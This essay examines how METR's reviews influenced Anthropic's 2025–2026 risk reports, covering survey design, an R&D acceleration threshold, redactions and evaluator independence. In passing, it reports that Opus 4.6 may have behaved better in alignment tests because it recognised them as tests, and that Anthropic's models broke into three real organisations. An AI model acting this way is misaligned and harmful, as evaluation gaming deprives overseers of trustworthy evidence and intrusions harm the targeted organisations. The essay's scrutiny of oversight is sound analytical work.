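In October 2025, a review by METR led to a small change in what Anthropic disclosed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which measures how much computing a fixed set of methods would need to reach the same performance. It did not disclose the estimate itself.

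An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says the published risk report addressed many of the original issues. The drop in issues doesn't measure the number of edits to the report, because Anthropic settled some issues in conversation and METR added new ones. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on, and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the list of assumptions without Anthropic's answers.

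In March 2026, METR warned that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The change fits METR's criticism, but by then Anthropic had also learned that its models had broken into three real organisations, which would be reason enough to raise the rating.

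### The survey of 16 employees

The May review contains METR's most serious criticism. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in AI or any other field. Most of its automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

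The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%. Even if all 16 had ticked it, the survey would not have shown that the risk was very low.

Five participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them for clarification and reported that they had been forecasting something different or had changed their minds. It concluded that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that, according to Anthropic, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

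METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports since release that the model had automated a key field. An evaluator could not have used the lack of reports to advise on whether to release the model, because such evidence exists only after release.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for very small probabilities. It also argued that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because AI could greatly accelerate research while people still chose its direction. It suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as research spending or improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

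In its next report, in August, Anthropic discussed how much its research had sped up and used leading indicators to estimate it. METR's advice may have encouraged this, but Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration when METR began the earlier review, and had shared some of the results. By contrast, METR's part in the expected correction to the survey is well documented.

### A dispute over a factor of two

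One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, and if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

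METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. That is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, a difference that means very little when the measurements are so imprecise. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October progress had roughly doubled compared with a year earlier. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the range around this estimate was 1.3 to 3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

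METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. He also traced how Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its planned share sale:

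| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its wider assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

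The dates alone don't show whether METR influenced the decision. Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's work before publication, so it must have known at least some of the findings before 5 November. But it also had reasons of its own, including the risk of lawsuits that a company faces if its prospectus misleads investors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic was preparing its own analysis.

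Anthropic also based its decision on forecasts, whereas METR's dispute over the August report concerned past progress. METR may therefore have influenced the decision, but this is not documented. The decision had not clearly changed Anthropic's practice by mid-November. The company plans to record all critical AI development at the threshold and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems, but Zinner reports that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting it.

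### Influence without privileged access

Organisations that never work inside a company can also influence it by publishing comparisons or proposing rules. Public indexes have persuaded companies to disclose more. Z.ai, for example, admitted to the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing. It is less clear that indexes improve the practices they measure. Between the institute's 2025 and 2026 comparisons, outside testing expanded at Meta but shrank at Z.ai and Google DeepMind. The institute's scrutiny may have encouraged Meta to do more, though new staff or a more capable model would also explain the change.

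Shared benchmarks can directly affect a company's decisions. OpenAI uses ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the nonprofit FutureHouse, as one of the tests that inform its risk classifications. Benchmarks can also encourage the wrong behaviour. One developer published only the best of its 27 leaderboard scores.

METR has had some success in setting standards for evaluators. In May 2026 it said it wanted companies to give up general veto rights over its reviews and keep only the right to redact, and Anthropic accepted such terms for METR's placement in October. Under those terms, METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But METR was not solely responsible for the change, because other evaluators had asked for similar rights in an open letter and Anthropic's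 chief executive had promised such rights in September.

Research on open-weight models can change what companies do by showing that a method works. OpenMined's 2024 enclave trial with GPT-2 led to Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot with Gemini, and the link is easy to trace because OpenMined took part in both. The effect of a study like *Deep Ignorance* would be much harder to trace, because a developer could filter its training data in response without telling anyone.

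Evidence to legislators takes longer to have an effect. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack and how to anticipate similar incidents. Sponsors had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, so the testimony can't have influenced the audit rules in the original bill, which Congress was still considering in November. The idea behind METR's 2023 proposal has made more progress. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which was previously voluntary, and New York will do so from January 2027. Neither law restores Anthropic's promise to pause.

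### Convenient advice and unearned credit

Critics can fairly say that companies adopt the advice that is easiest to follow. OpenAI improved its experiments but kept its criteria secret, and Anthropic corrected its reports after abandoning its pause pledge. None of the documented changes described here stopped or delayed a model's release. This partly reflects what companies ask for. A reviewer restricted to improvements that take 14 working days will mostly suggest easy ones. Companies also have their own reasons to act on some findings, such as those about weaknesses in their internal monitoring.

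Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report, so Anthropic could in principle face a review that its management didn't arrange. The trust had not requested one for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a request would make it harder for management to submit only the sections it felt confident about.

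A review can also give a company credit that the evaluator never meant to give, because readers may assume the review was more thorough than it was. In 2024, METR tried to correct this impression of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. It said it had not audited the models, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a decision to release a model. It had tested GPT-4 before its release, but had been unable to fine-tune it and had not tested the final version.

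METR now has far more access, but readers can still misunderstand its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating in May 2026, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A company that quoted the agreement and left out the reason would get credit for an argument METR had rejected. METR reduces this risk by giving separate ratings for the reasoning, the information provided and its agreement with each claim.

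The depth of the reviews also varies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report to review this section. They call their review relatively lightweight. It could reveal weak arguments but not independently confirm the facts behind them. METR's 11-week assessment of research speed was far more thorough, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors go faster and so increase the risk. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement, including its estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of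 its own AI.

Evaluators may also soften their criticism to keep their access, as METR and Redwood acknowledged after investigating OpenAI's agents. METR's published reviews don't look especially soft. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it said Anthropic had understated the acceleration. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in both May and October but allowed publication without redactions.

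This record can't rule out self-censorship, because nobody outside METR knows which criticisms it considered and left out. The record is better evidence against outright suppression, at least in the May case, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. Outsiders could therefore have noticed if no review appeared.
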